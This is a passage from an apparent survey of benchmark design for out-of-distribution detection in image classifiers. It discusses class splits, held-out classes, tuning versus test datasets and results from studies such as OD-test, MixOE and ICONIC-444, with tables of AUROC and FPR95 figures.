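- When it reconstructs one part of an image, it can't use the features of that part or its neighbours.
- It adds random noise to the input features during training, so that a plain copy would be wrong.
- Every layer of its decoder includes learned vectors that reflect the ID training images.

UniAD was tested on four splits of CIFAR-10 into five ID classes and five OOD classes, without using the class labels. US and MKD train one network to imitate another on ID images, then compare the two. PANDA adapts pretrained features to the ID images. FCDD learns to map ID images close to a centre, and FCDD+OE also trains on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images as examples of OOD data. The values are AUROCs in percent.

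| ID classes | US | FCDD | FCDD+OE | PANDA | MKD | UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer | 51.3 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 84.4 |
| Dog, frog, horse, ship, truck | 51.3 | 50.3 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 80.9 |
| Airplane, bird, deer, frog, ship | 63.9 | 59.2 | 85.3 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 93.0 |
| Automobile, cat, dog, horse, truck | 56.8 | 58.5 | 85.0 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 90.6 |
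| Mean | 55.9 | 55.8 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 87.2 |

US and FCDD perform close to chance on the first two splits. UniAD is the best detector on all four splits, but its features come from a network trained on ImageNet, whose labels include many dogs and vehicles. Its results therefore don't show how well a detector could do without labelled data.

All four splits have the same ratio of ID to OOD classes, yet every detector does better on average on the last two than on the first two, by about 9 points for UniAD. This is probably because the first two splits separate cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, while the last two keep each pair together. Swapping the ID and OOD sides changes UniAD's AUROC by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. Ten classes can be split five-versus-five in 252 ways, so a mean over four splits depends heavily on which four the researchers chose.

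### Joint labels, dataset names or no labels

A benchmark builder who combines CIFAR-10, SVHN and DTD can train one classifier on all 10 + 10 + 47 = 67 classes, train it only to predict which dataset an image came from, or use a detector that needs no labels. Dataset labels require no extra annotation, but a network can often tell three datasets apart by their colours or blur, so training on them does little to teach it what a frog looks like. In the simplified model of Long and colleagues, a classifier with three labels can use at most two dimensions to separate images, compared with 66 for one with 67 labels.

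In *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection*, Lee and Lee (2020) varied the number of labels while keeping the images the same. Their ID data were ten kinds of car from ImageNet, and the OOD data were other vehicles, such as golf carts and mountain bikes. They first merged the ten kinds into two groups and trained a classifier to tell them apart, then repeated the test with more, smaller groups. Going from two groups to ten raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.71 for the softmax baseline and from 0.57 to 0.77 for ODIN.

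The gain was smaller on cats and dogs. Going from 2 groups to 16 raised the softmax baseline's score from 0.78 to 0.85, but ODIN's only from 0.76 to 0.77. With 44 kinds of mammal in four groups, the softmax baseline's score ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, depending on which level of the ImageNet hierarchy was used to form the groups.

Labels also helped when Lee and Lee increased the number of ID classes while keeping five CIFAR-10 classes as OOD. The first two detectors below learn from rotated images without class labels, and the third is the softmax baseline on a classifier with a label for each ID class.

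| ID classes | Self-supervised detector (SSL) | Rotation detector (RotNet) | Classifier with ID labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The larger ID sets include cats while dogs are OOD, so the number of classes may not fully explain the fall in the first two columns. But the labelled classifier was tested on the same images and did no worse with five ID classes than with two. This supports using joint labels rather than dataset names when class labels exist, although Lee and Lee did not test whole datasets.

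### One detector or one per dataset

A builder can also train a separate detector for each ID dataset and flag an image only if all of them flag it. An OOD image then passes if any detector accepts it. If three detectors each accept 10% of OOD images, and their mistakes are independent, together they accept 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 classes, with every choice of two, five or nine ID classes. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each ratio. It leaves out one unusually good result for DROCC, with airplanes and ships as ID, where both versions scored about 0.83.

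| Detector | 2 ID, 8 OOD | 5 ID, 5 OOD | 9 ID, 1 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCC, one for all | 0.473–0.725 | 0.432–0.722 | 0.411–0.715 |
| DROCC, one per class | 0.422–0.691 | 0.381–0.702 | 0.344–0.690 |
| DeepSVDD, one for all | 0.409–0.762 | 0.338–0.711 | 0.306–0.684 |
| DeepSVDD, one per class | 0.415–0.752 | 0.348–0.691 | 0.358–0.586 |

They conclude that one joint detector is better. The ranges support this for DROCC, but the evidence for DeepSVDD is mixed. Its joint version has a higher best result than the separate version at every ratio but a lower worst result, especially with nine ID classes. The lowest and highest values alone can't show which version is better on average.

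Singh and colleagues also offer a proof that the joint detector always has a higher AUROC than the separate detectors. The proof assumes that the joint detector's probabilities equal the average of those from the separate detectors, which training doesn't guarantee. They also argue that separate detectors accept more images of every kind as their number grows. This is a problem at a fixed threshold, but it need not lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The two-centre example is a counterexample to the general claim, because taking the smaller of two separate distances gives an AUROC of 0.93, while using one distance from the joint mean gives 0.03. A deep network is less constrained than the detector in this example, because it can learn to map both datasets to the same centre.

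The results of You and colleagues on industrial images seem to point the other way. MVTec-AD has 15 categories, such as bottles, cables and leather, and the OOD images show damaged examples. Most detectors did much worse with one model for all categories than with one model for each:

| Detector | AUROC, one model per category | AUROC, one model for all |
|---|---|---|
| DRAEM | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| CutPaste | 96.1% | 77.5% |
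| PaDiM | 95.5% | 84.2% |
| UniAD | 96.6% | 96.5% |

The separate models had an advantage here, because each one was tested only on images of its own category. Someone has to know that an image shows a bottle before sending it to the bottle model. In the test by Singh and colleagues, every separate detector was run on every image. A benchmark with several ID datasets has to do the same, unless the system will be given the source of each image when in use.

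### Unequal treatment of the ID datasets

Separate detectors can have different score scales, and even one joint detector can score the ID datasets very differently. A threshold that rejects 5% of pooled ID images may reject 1%, 1% and 13% of three equally large datasets. Reporting only the pooled rate would hide the 13% rejection rate on the third dataset.

Differences in variety alone can cause this. Suppose the detector measures plain distance from the nearest dataset centre in one dimension, and two datasets have a standard deviation of 1 while the third has 1.7. A threshold of 2.58 then gives almost exactly the rates above. Dividing each distance by its dataset's standard deviation would allow a threshold of 1.96, which rejects 5% of each dataset. But the detector would then accept everything within 3.3 of the third centre instead of 2.58, so it would accept more OOD images near the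 most varied dataset.

With natural sampling, where each dataset contributes all its images, a threshold can reject every image from a small dataset without this showing in the overall result. CIFAR-10, SVHN and DTD have 164,929 images in total, and DTD provides 3.4% of them. A threshold that rejects 5% of this pool could reject every DTD image and only 1.6% of the others.

Sampling also affects the detector itself. If the ID dataset at −3 in the two-centre example has nine times as many images as the one at +3, the overall mean moves from 0 to −2.4. The detector that measures distance from this mean then has an AUROC of 0.88 for the large dataset and 0.02 for the small one. Pooling the test images in the same proportion gives a respectable-looking 0.80, even though the detector scores nearly all images from the small dataset as more unusual than the OOD images. The plain average of the two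 AUROCs is 0.45.

Equal sampling in the test prevents large datasets from dominating the result, but rejection rates can still differ widely between ID datasets, for example 1%, 1% and 13%. A benchmark therefore needs to report the rejection rate and AUROC for each ID dataset as well as the average. Natural sampling is more appropriate for the headline number if the dataset proportions match those in the intended use, but the sizes of public datasets rarely match them.

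### Several styles of the same classes

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) introduces OODDB, a benchmark with the closest published setting to an ID group made of several datasets. It uses DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. In the multi-source settings, the detector learns 50 ID classes from five styles. The test images all come from the sixth style and cover the ID classes and 50 OOD classes.

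Each of the six styles is the test style once, which gives six settings. OODDB's *Datasets* page lists 153,696 images for the 100 classes, along with three random divisions of the classes into ID and OOD. OODDB's *OOD Detection Benchmark* page recommends averaging over all three divisions.

Scores in these settings were moderate. Cappio Borlino and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.722 by measuring the distance from an image's DINOv2 features to the average of each ID class. DINOv2 is a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images. The best network trained only on ImageNet-1K reached 0.617. MCM with CLIP scored highest, at 0.817, but it uses only the names of the ID classes, so its result would be the same whether the training images came in one style or five.

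Further training on the five styles improved the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features from 0.713 to 0.748 but worsened its FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues attribute this to the features becoming specialised in the ID classes, which left some OOD images closer to those classes. Averaging the network's weights from before and after this training raised the AUROC further, to 0.786.

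OODDB tests whether a detector can recognise new content when the style is also new. All test images in a setting have the same style, so the detector can't use style to tell which are OOD. In a three-versus-two split of whole datasets, it can sometimes identify the OOD images by differences in look. The ID datasets in such a split may also have no classes in common, whereas OODDB's five training styles share all 50 classes.

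### Three-versus-two against one-versus-four

No published study seems to compare three-versus-two and one-versus-four splits of the same whole datasets. Existing results come from splitting the classes within one dataset, where detection was usually harder when more classes were in-distribution (ID). Extending this finding to whole datasets is an inference, and the size of the effect probably depends on which datasets are added to the ID group.

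In the 12-pair results from Rouzoumka and colleagues, faces were easy to detect when SVHN was ID but not when CIFAR-10 was. Adding CIFAR-10 to an SVHN ID set could therefore make faces much harder to detect. Adding SVHN to a CIFAR-10 ID set might have little effect on detecting CIFAR-100 images, because few of them resemble house numbers.

A small test by Singh and colleagues also shows that the choice of OOD data can matter more than the number of ID classes. They photographed five kinds of recyclable object, such as glass bottles and cardboard boxes. With four kinds as ID and the fifth as OOD, DeepSVDD had a mean AUROC of 0.58. With all five as ID and assorted trash as OOD, it reached 0.90, despite the extra ID class.

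A direct comparison would take little compute with a detector such as DN2, which needs no training on the ID data. The experimenter could run both full rotations on the five datasets, using the same total number of reference images for every split. For each ordered pair of datasets, the effect of adding two more ID datasets would be the pair's average AUROC in the three-versus-two rotation minus its AUROC in the one-versus-four rotation.

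## Holding out classes within one dataset

A benchmark builder can take ID and OOD images from the same dataset by removing some classes before training and using them as OOD test data. Because both groups come from the same source, a detector has to rely more on what the images show. Researchers often call this task open-set recognition.

The procedure is:

1. Choose the classes to hold out.
2. Remove all their images from the training data, and from the data for choosing the detector's settings.
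3. Train a new classifier with one output for each remaining class.
4. Run the detector on test images of the remaining classes (ID) and the held-out classes (OOD).
5. Repeat with other classes held out, and report each split as well as the average.

The number of held-out classes changes the ID task. For CIFAR-10, the common choices are:

| Design | ID classes | OOD classes | Possible splits | ID test images | OOD test images |
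|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class out | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Half the classes out | 5 | 5 | 252 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One class in | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

When one class is held out, the classifier still learns nearly the full task. When half the classes are held out, it learns fewer distinctions, and the difficulty of detection depends on whether similar classes end up on opposite sides of the split, as in the four CIFAR-10 splits used for UniAD. When only one class is in-distribution, the softmax baseline can't work because a softmax over a single output always equals 1, so the detector needs another way to learn what the class looks like.

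*Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) recommends holding out one class at a time and advises against keeping one class as ID and holding out the rest. A system that recognises many kinds of object has to accept all of them, so a test with a single ID class doesn't match its use. Systems that need to accept only one kind of object usually look for subtle variations of it, such as defects, but in a test with one ID class from CIFAR-10, the OOD images show entirely different things.

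### The argument for held-out classes

Ahmed and Courville's argument against using other datasets as OOD data has three premises:

1. Datasets differ in ways that have nothing to do with content, such as how people collected, cropped and compressed the images.
2. Detectors can use these differences to separate the datasets.
3. In practice, a detector should flag new content and ignore such differences.

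If all three are true, a high score on out-of-distribution images from another dataset is weak evidence that a detector can recognise new content. A benchmark should then take both groups of images from the same source and vary only the classes.

To support the second premise, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that models the colour values of single pixels with a mixture of three Gaussians per colour channel. It has no information about shapes, so it cannot recognise objects. They tested it with CIFAR-10 as ID and measured average precision (explained below). A random detector would score about 50% when the ID and OOD sides are equally large, as they usually are in tests against other datasets, and 10% when one CIFAR-10 class is held out.

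| OOD data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten | 11.2% |

The detector separates four of the five other datasets almost perfectly but does barely better than chance on held-out classes. An even simpler score, the amount of edges in the image, reached about 87.5% on cropped LSUN images, which are mostly patches of uniform colour.

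This experiment shows that simple differences between the datasets are enough to separate them, but it doesn't show that ODIN or the softmax baseline uses those differences. More direct evidence for that comes from the SC-OOD experiment, in which changing the resizing method made ODIN's results much worse.

The third premise depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville point out that a kitchen with a bed in the middle is unusual for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still identify the bed. They also give examples where detecting new content matters. A tool that identifies species from photographs should refer an unknown species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should not assign a new disease to a known category.

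Taking both groups from one dataset doesn't remove every irrelevant difference between them. Ahmed and Courville note that photographs of ringneck snakes often show them in someone's hand and that race cars usually appear on race tracks, so a detector could flag either from the surroundings. They recommend repeated splits because a single split might happen to favour a detector that relies on such clues.

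### Results with one class held out

Ahmed and Courville report average precision because OOD images are rare in their tests and in the uses they have in mind. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Average precision lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision at each step k, weighted by the increase in recall:

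average precision = Σ precision_k × (recall_k − recall_(k−1)).

In the earlier example with eight images, the OOD images have scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4, and one ID image has a score of 6. Precision is 1 at thresholds 8 and 7, 3/4 at 5, and 4/5 at 4. Recall rises by 1/4 at each of these thresholds, so average precision is the mean of the four precisions, 0.89. With ten copies of every ID image, the precisions at 5 and 4 fall to 3/13 and 4/14, and average precision falls to 0.63, while AUROC stays at 0.875. Average precision therefore depends on how common OOD images are, and for a detector that gives random scores, it roughly equals the share of OOD images in the test.

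Ahmed and Courville tested on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (whose ten classes are similar to CIFAR-10's), and five groups of related classes from ImageNet. The table gives the average over all choices of held-out class.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Softmax baseline | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
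| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

ODIN is nearly perfect in the older tests against resized Tiny ImageNet images, but on CIFAR-10 it gains less than two points over the softmax baseline. This may be partly because Ahmed and Courville used fixed constants for ODIN instead of tuning them on OOD images.

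Which class is held out has a much larger effect. On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline reached 49.1% with deer held out but only 14.1% with automobiles held out, probably because trucks were still an in-distribution class.

They also tried to improve the features by training the same network to predict how far an image had been rotated. The extra task raised the softmax baseline from 34.9% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.1% to 24.4% on STL-10. On the ImageNet groups it added at most 1.7 points, about as much as results varied between training runs.

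Higher classification accuracy alone did not improve detection. Hiding a square near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image raised accuracy from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. Ahmed and Courville take this as a warning that better accuracy can come with worse detection, but the drop in average precision is within the variation between runs.

### Images from other sources

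The main objection to the third premise is that deployed systems also receive images from other sources. A bird classifier may get photographs of cars as well as unknown birds, or images from a faulty camera. A benchmark with only held-out classes doesn't test how a detector handles such images. Ahmed and Courville accept that tests on other datasets can serve as a preliminary check or help diagnose unusual failures.

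In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested OOD detectors on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, each with many similar classes. For each dataset, they held out some classes as one OOD test and used the other three datasets as another.

The MixOE paper compares the softmax baseline with two detectors that also train on photographs from the web. Outlier Exposure (OE) trains the classifier to give every ID class equal probability on these photographs. MixOE, the paper's own method, blends an ID image with a web photograph. If the ID image has weight λ, the training target is λ times its correct label plus (1 − λ) times equal probabilities for all classes, so confidence should fall gradually as the image becomes less ID-like. The web collection excludes 491,000 photographs related to the four subjects, so that the training outliers would not reveal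 the test classes.

The table gives FPR95, calculated from their results and averaged over three splits. "Other" means the other three datasets, and "held out" means the held-out classes.

| ID dataset | Softmax, other | Softmax, held out | OE, other | OE, held out | MixOE, other | MixOE, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 28.8% | 78.6% | 1.2% | 79.9% | 0.7% | 70.5% |
| Cars | 12.6% | 43.9% | 0.1% | 47.5% | 0.1% | 31.1% |
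| Butterflies | 11.5% | 67.2% | 6.6% | 69.0% | 6.1% | 59.8% |
| Birds | 31.3% | 77.6% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 8.1% | 73.3% |

The MixOE columns are for the version that pastes part of one image into the other.

Outlier Exposure (OE) detects images from other datasets almost perfectly but does slightly worse than the softmax baseline on held-out classes. When the in-distribution classes were birds, EnergyOE, a related detector, was the best of eleven on other datasets and narrowly the worst on held-out birds. Someone who chose EnergyOE for its results on other datasets would have a poor detector for new species.

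The objection is a good reason to add images from other sources, but not to replace the held-out classes with them, because the two tests measure different abilities.

### Noise, another dataset and held-out classes

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of OOD data on the same classifiers. They trained one classifier on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and another on 217 of the 434 classes in Places-434, a larger version of Places365. They tested each classifier against random noise, the other dataset and the held-out half of its own dataset. They removed 18 classes that occur in both datasets.

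The table gives AUROCs for four detectors on ordinarily trained classifiers. OpenMax uses how extreme an image's distance from the nearest class average is.

| ID data | Detector | Noise | Other dataset | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Softmax baseline | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| ImageNet | ODIN | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet | OpenMax | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.741 |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 0.886 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
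| Places | Softmax baseline | 0.758 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Places | ODIN | 0.889 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| Places | OpenMax | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.625 |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

Noise was the easiest to detect in every row. Held-out classes were usually the hardest, but with Mahalanobis the other dataset was harder in both cases. The noise results may overstate performance, because Roady and colleagues tuned the detectors' constants on noise.

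Each row uses the same classifier and ID classes, so differences within a row come from the OOD data. Comparing ImageNet with Places is less informative because the Places classifier was right on only 55.1% of its own test images, compared with 78.0% for the ImageNet classifier.

Roady and colleagues also trained classifiers to be uncertain on a background class. For the ImageNet classifier, this raised the softmax baseline's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.910 on the other dataset but only from 0.785 to 0.795 on held-out classes. For the Places classifier, AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.860 on the other dataset and from 0.589 to 0.600 on held-out classes. In the tests with large gains, the background images used in training came from the same dataset as the OOD images, which was Places for the ImageNet classifier and ImageNet for the Places classifier.

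### Held-out classes at ImageNet scale

Holding out each ImageNet-1K class in turn would require training 1,000 classifiers. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which Vaze and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by taking its OOD classes from ImageNet-21K classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K. Researchers can therefore use classifiers already trained on ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard comes from this benchmark.

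In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han tested semantic shift and covariate shift separately, using the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) for semantic shift and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for covariate shift. Older tests, such as those that use Places as the out-of-distribution dataset, mix the two shifts.

SSB separates the two shifts imperfectly because many SSB-hard images contain ID objects. The later ImageNet-OOD test set also takes its classes from ImageNet-21K but is designed to avoid this contamination. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, far more than NINCO.

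Wang, Vaze and Han first compared detectors on small datasets. In one group of tests, they used CIFAR-10 as ID and six other datasets as OOD. In the second group, they held out classes from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, or trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and used 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as OOD. Detectors that did well in one group generally did well in the other. Outlier Exposure (OE) was almost perfect on the six other datasets and also among the best on held-out classes.

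At ImageNet scale, OE lost this lead, while the maximum logit score, which uses the largest output before the softmax, still performed well. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute OE's earlier success largely to overlap between its training outliers and the OOD test images, as measured by distances between their features. They found it hard to collect outliers that cover the possible shifts for a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

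Detector rankings changed in some comparisons but not in others. On small datasets, rankings were similar whether the OOD images came from held-out classes or from other datasets. In Roady and colleagues' tests for ImageNet, ODIN was the best of the four detectors in the table on all three kinds of OOD data. For Places, OpenMax was best on images from the other dataset and Mahalanobis was best on held-out classes. The clearest reversals involve detectors trained on outliers, such as OE and EnergyOE. OE's fall at ImageNet scale can't be attributed to the change of grouping alone, because dataset size and outlier coverage changed too.

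### Different draws of classes

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues randomly chose the held-out classes three times for each dataset. The table shows the FPR95, calculated from their results, for the softmax baseline on each split.

| Dataset | ID / held-out classes | Held-out classes as OOD | Other datasets as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 / 10 | 70.1%, 84.1%, 81.5% | 25.0%, 38.4%, 22.9% |
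| Cars | 150 / 46 | 41.5%, 43.7%, 46.5% | 4.5%, 12.0%, 21.2% |
| Butterflies | 150 / 50 | 70.1%, 68.2%, 63.4% | 12.9%, 10.1%, 11.6% |
| Birds | 200 / 55 | 77.4%, 77.7%, 77.7% | 27.7%, 32.6%, 33.6% |

For held-out aircraft, the results differ by 14 points between the first two splits, more than MixOE's average gain of 8 points. Each aircraft split has about 330 OOD images, so image sampling alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. But those images come from only ten classes, and one unusually easy or hard class has a large effect on the result.

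The draw also changes which classes are ID. For cars, FPR95 on OOD images from the same three other datasets rose from 4.5% to 21.2%. The difference must come from the ID classes or the training run, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Two detectors can rank differently on different splits. The version of MixOE that blends whole images lowered FPR95 on held-out aircraft by 11.5 and 8.7 points on the first two splits but raised it by 2.0 points on the third. A benchmark should therefore use several splits, compare detectors on the same ones, and report the results for each split as well as their average. Additional splits matter most when few classes are held out.

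### Familiar and inseparable classes

A class removed from the training set may still have been in the network's pretraining data. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, which includes monarchs and other butterflies, so the network may already have been trained on a butterfly held out of their dataset. SSB and ImageNet-OOD have the same problem when the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of their OOD classes.

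Other held-out classes are almost impossible to recognise as new. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of the viceroy butterfly, which differs from the monarch by a black line across its hindwing. Only the monarch is an ImageNet-1K class, and every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. A classifier that is never trained to separate the two species is unlikely to retain information about the line.

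Some classes look alike in photographs because they differ in how people use the objects, as with Galil and colleagues' example of a billiard cue ball and a table tennis ball. Their software lets users exclude such pairs, as well as animals that only an expert could tell apart. The viceroy butterfly, which resembles the monarch, should stay in the test if the model will catalogue species, but labelling it a monarch may be good enough for an album of holiday photographs.

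Broad ID classes create a related problem, since it is unclear whether a new dog breed, for example, is OOD for CIFAR-10. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues likewise question whether a CIFAR-10 classifier should flag a leopard or accept it as a kind of cat, and they chose datasets with narrow classes to avoid this ambiguity.

### Choosing classes by difficulty

Galil and colleagues developed a way to choose OOD classes at several levels of difficulty. They start with ImageNet-21K and remove the ImageNet-1K classes, along with broader and narrower versions of them, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is ID. They also remove duplicates and pairs in which one object is part of the other or usually appears with it, such as a pool table and a pool ball. For each classifier, they then:

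1. Take 200 images of each remaining class, using 150 to estimate its difficulty and 50 for the test.
2. Average the classifier's confidence over the 150 images. A high average means that the class is hard to detect as OOD.
3. Sort the classes from lowest to highest confidence.
4. Form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes by moving along the sorted list one class at a time.
5. Pick the easiest group, the hardest group and nine evenly spaced groups between them, which gives levels 0 to 10.
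6. Calculate the AUROC for each level from the 50 test images per class and the ID test images.

Using separate images for estimating and testing prevents the same lucky or unlucky images from determining both the level and the result.

The choice of OOD classes depends on the classifier because a class that is hard for one may be easier for another. An earlier dataset, ImageNet-O, consists of images that ResNet-50 failed to detect as OOD. In a test of 525 classifiers, ResNet-50 did worst on it, so the dataset exaggerated that network's weakness. Galil and colleagues found that most OOD classes appeared at each difficulty level for at least one classifier, although a few, such as the viceroy, were at the hardest level for most or all classifiers.

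AUROC fell as the level rose and was close to chance at level 10. With the same detector, the ranking of classifiers stayed similar across levels. Changing the detector had less predictable effects. Replacing the softmax baseline with ODIN improved AUROC for one large vision transformer by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10, but made detection worse for some other classifiers.

Galil and colleagues also found that the maximum logit score did worse than the softmax baseline on most classifiers, though it helped some vision transformers greatly. This seems to conflict with the score's good results in tests by Wang, Vaze and Han. The different networks may explain part of this, and so may the protocol, since Galil and colleagues choose new OOD classes for every combination of classifier and detector.

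At level 10, that protocol tests each detector on the classes that are hardest for it, so two detectors' AUROCs are computed on different images. This is useful for finding a detector's weaknesses, but comparing detectors directly also requires a fixed set of OOD classes.

Pretraining also complicates the results. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better than otherwise identical ones without it, especially at the easier levels. Their features may be better, but they had probably also seen labeled images of many of the OOD classes.

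### ICONIC-444

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents a dataset built for choosing ID and OOD classes from a common source. It has 3,132,406 images in 444 classes, of which 387 are food, such as nuts and grains, and 57 are other materials, such as glass and stones. An industrial sorting machine photographed each object once as it fell past a camera in front of a blue background. The team ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so the images should rarely contain objects from another class.

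This makes the source nearly identical for ID images and the first two groups of OOD data:

- Near-OOD data are food classes outside the ID task.
- Far-OOD data are non-food classes.
- Extreme-OOD data come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures.
- Synthetic OOD data imitate 25 kinds of problem, including camera failures and damaged files.

There are four ID tasks, with 7 almond products, 12 wheat varieties, 29 seeds and kernels, or 324 kinds of undamaged food. The near-OOD group changes with the task, so almonds can be ID in one task and OOD in another. The larger tasks have hundreds of thousands of training images, so it is practical to train a network without ImageNet pretraining and avoid exposing it to the held-out classes.

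Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc detectors. The table gives FPR95 for four of them, averaged over the four tasks, two network types and three training runs.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| KNN | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Softmax baseline | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |

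At this threshold, GRAM perfectly separates the extreme group (images from other sources) from the ID images, but it accepts over a third of the near-OOD images, which come from the same camera as the ID images. A benchmark with only the extreme group would make GRAM appear to have solved the problem.

The ranking also differs from the one on ImageNet. SCALE is among the best detectors on ImageNet with the original training method, but it is far behind GRAM and KNN on ICONIC-444. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the uniform images, which seem to give more regular features and so favour detectors that use those features directly. Results on ICONIC-444 are therefore more relevant to controlled settings such as sorting machines than to ordinary photographs.

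They also report FPR99, the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 99% of ID images, because a factory can rarely afford to throw away 5% of its good products. At this threshold, GRAM accepts 54.6% of near-OOD images and 36.9% of far-OOD images.

Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. In the almond task with one of the networks, GRAM accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts at the usual 95% threshold. But it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets, which a person would easily distinguish from almonds.

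## Keeping tuning data apart from test data

When a detector needs OOD images for tuning, researchers usually tune it on one half of an OOD dataset and test it on the other. A good score on the second half shows that the detector has not just memorised individual images. But both halves come from the same dataset, so the detector may only have learned to recognise that dataset.

Suppose CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset and someone tunes a detector on half of SVHN. The detector could end up with a rule as narrow as "flag any image with a digit in the middle". Its AUROC would be close to 1 on the other half of SVHN. On CelebA it would be close to 0.5, because neither faces nor CIFAR-10 photographs have digits in the middle. In use, OOD images can come from sources nobody tuned on, so the CelebA result is a better guide to how the detector would perform.

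The digit rule relies on dataset identity, the features that reveal which dataset an image came from. To expose such a rule, a benchmark needs one OOD dataset for tuning and a different one for testing.

### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, built this requirement into a procedure called OD-test. Each experiment uses one ID dataset, one tuning OOD dataset and one test OOD dataset:

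1. Train a classifier or another model on the ID training images.
2. Choose the detector's constants, including its threshold, with held-out ID images and the tuning OOD dataset.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on ID test images and the test OOD dataset, giving both sides equal weight.
4. Repeat with every other choice of tuning and test dataset, and average the results.

Accuracy is a stricter measure than AUROC because it requires a threshold chosen on the tuning data to also work on the test data. For example, a detector may give scores of about 1 to ID images, 10 to the tuning OOD images and 3 to the test OOD images. A threshold halfway between 1 and 10 classifies every test OOD image as ID, so the accuracy is 50% even though the AUROC is perfect.

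Shafaei and colleagues used six ID datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the 96 by 96 pixel photographs of STL-10. They also used each of these as OOD data, along with a seventh dataset and two kinds of random noise. They compared ordinary tests on 46 pairs of datasets with OD-test on 308 triples.

The clearest result came from a network trained directly to separate the ID dataset from the tuning dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to the tuning data, the more testing on the same two datasets overstated its accuracy.

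ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Comparing an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image beat the softmax baseline on average, but its accuracy fell towards chance on larger images. These accuracies come from old networks. The comparison between the two kinds of test is less dated, because it applies both to the same methods.

Even OD-test may be too generous to detection methods. The totals of 46 and 308 fit a design in which two ID datasets have seven usable OOD sets each, the other four have eight, and each OOD set used for tuning is paired with every other one for testing. The average would then include triples that tune on CIFAR-10 and test on STL-10, which has similar classes, or that tune on one kind of noise and test on the other. Shafaei and colleagues themselves recommend tuning and test datasets with no classes in common.

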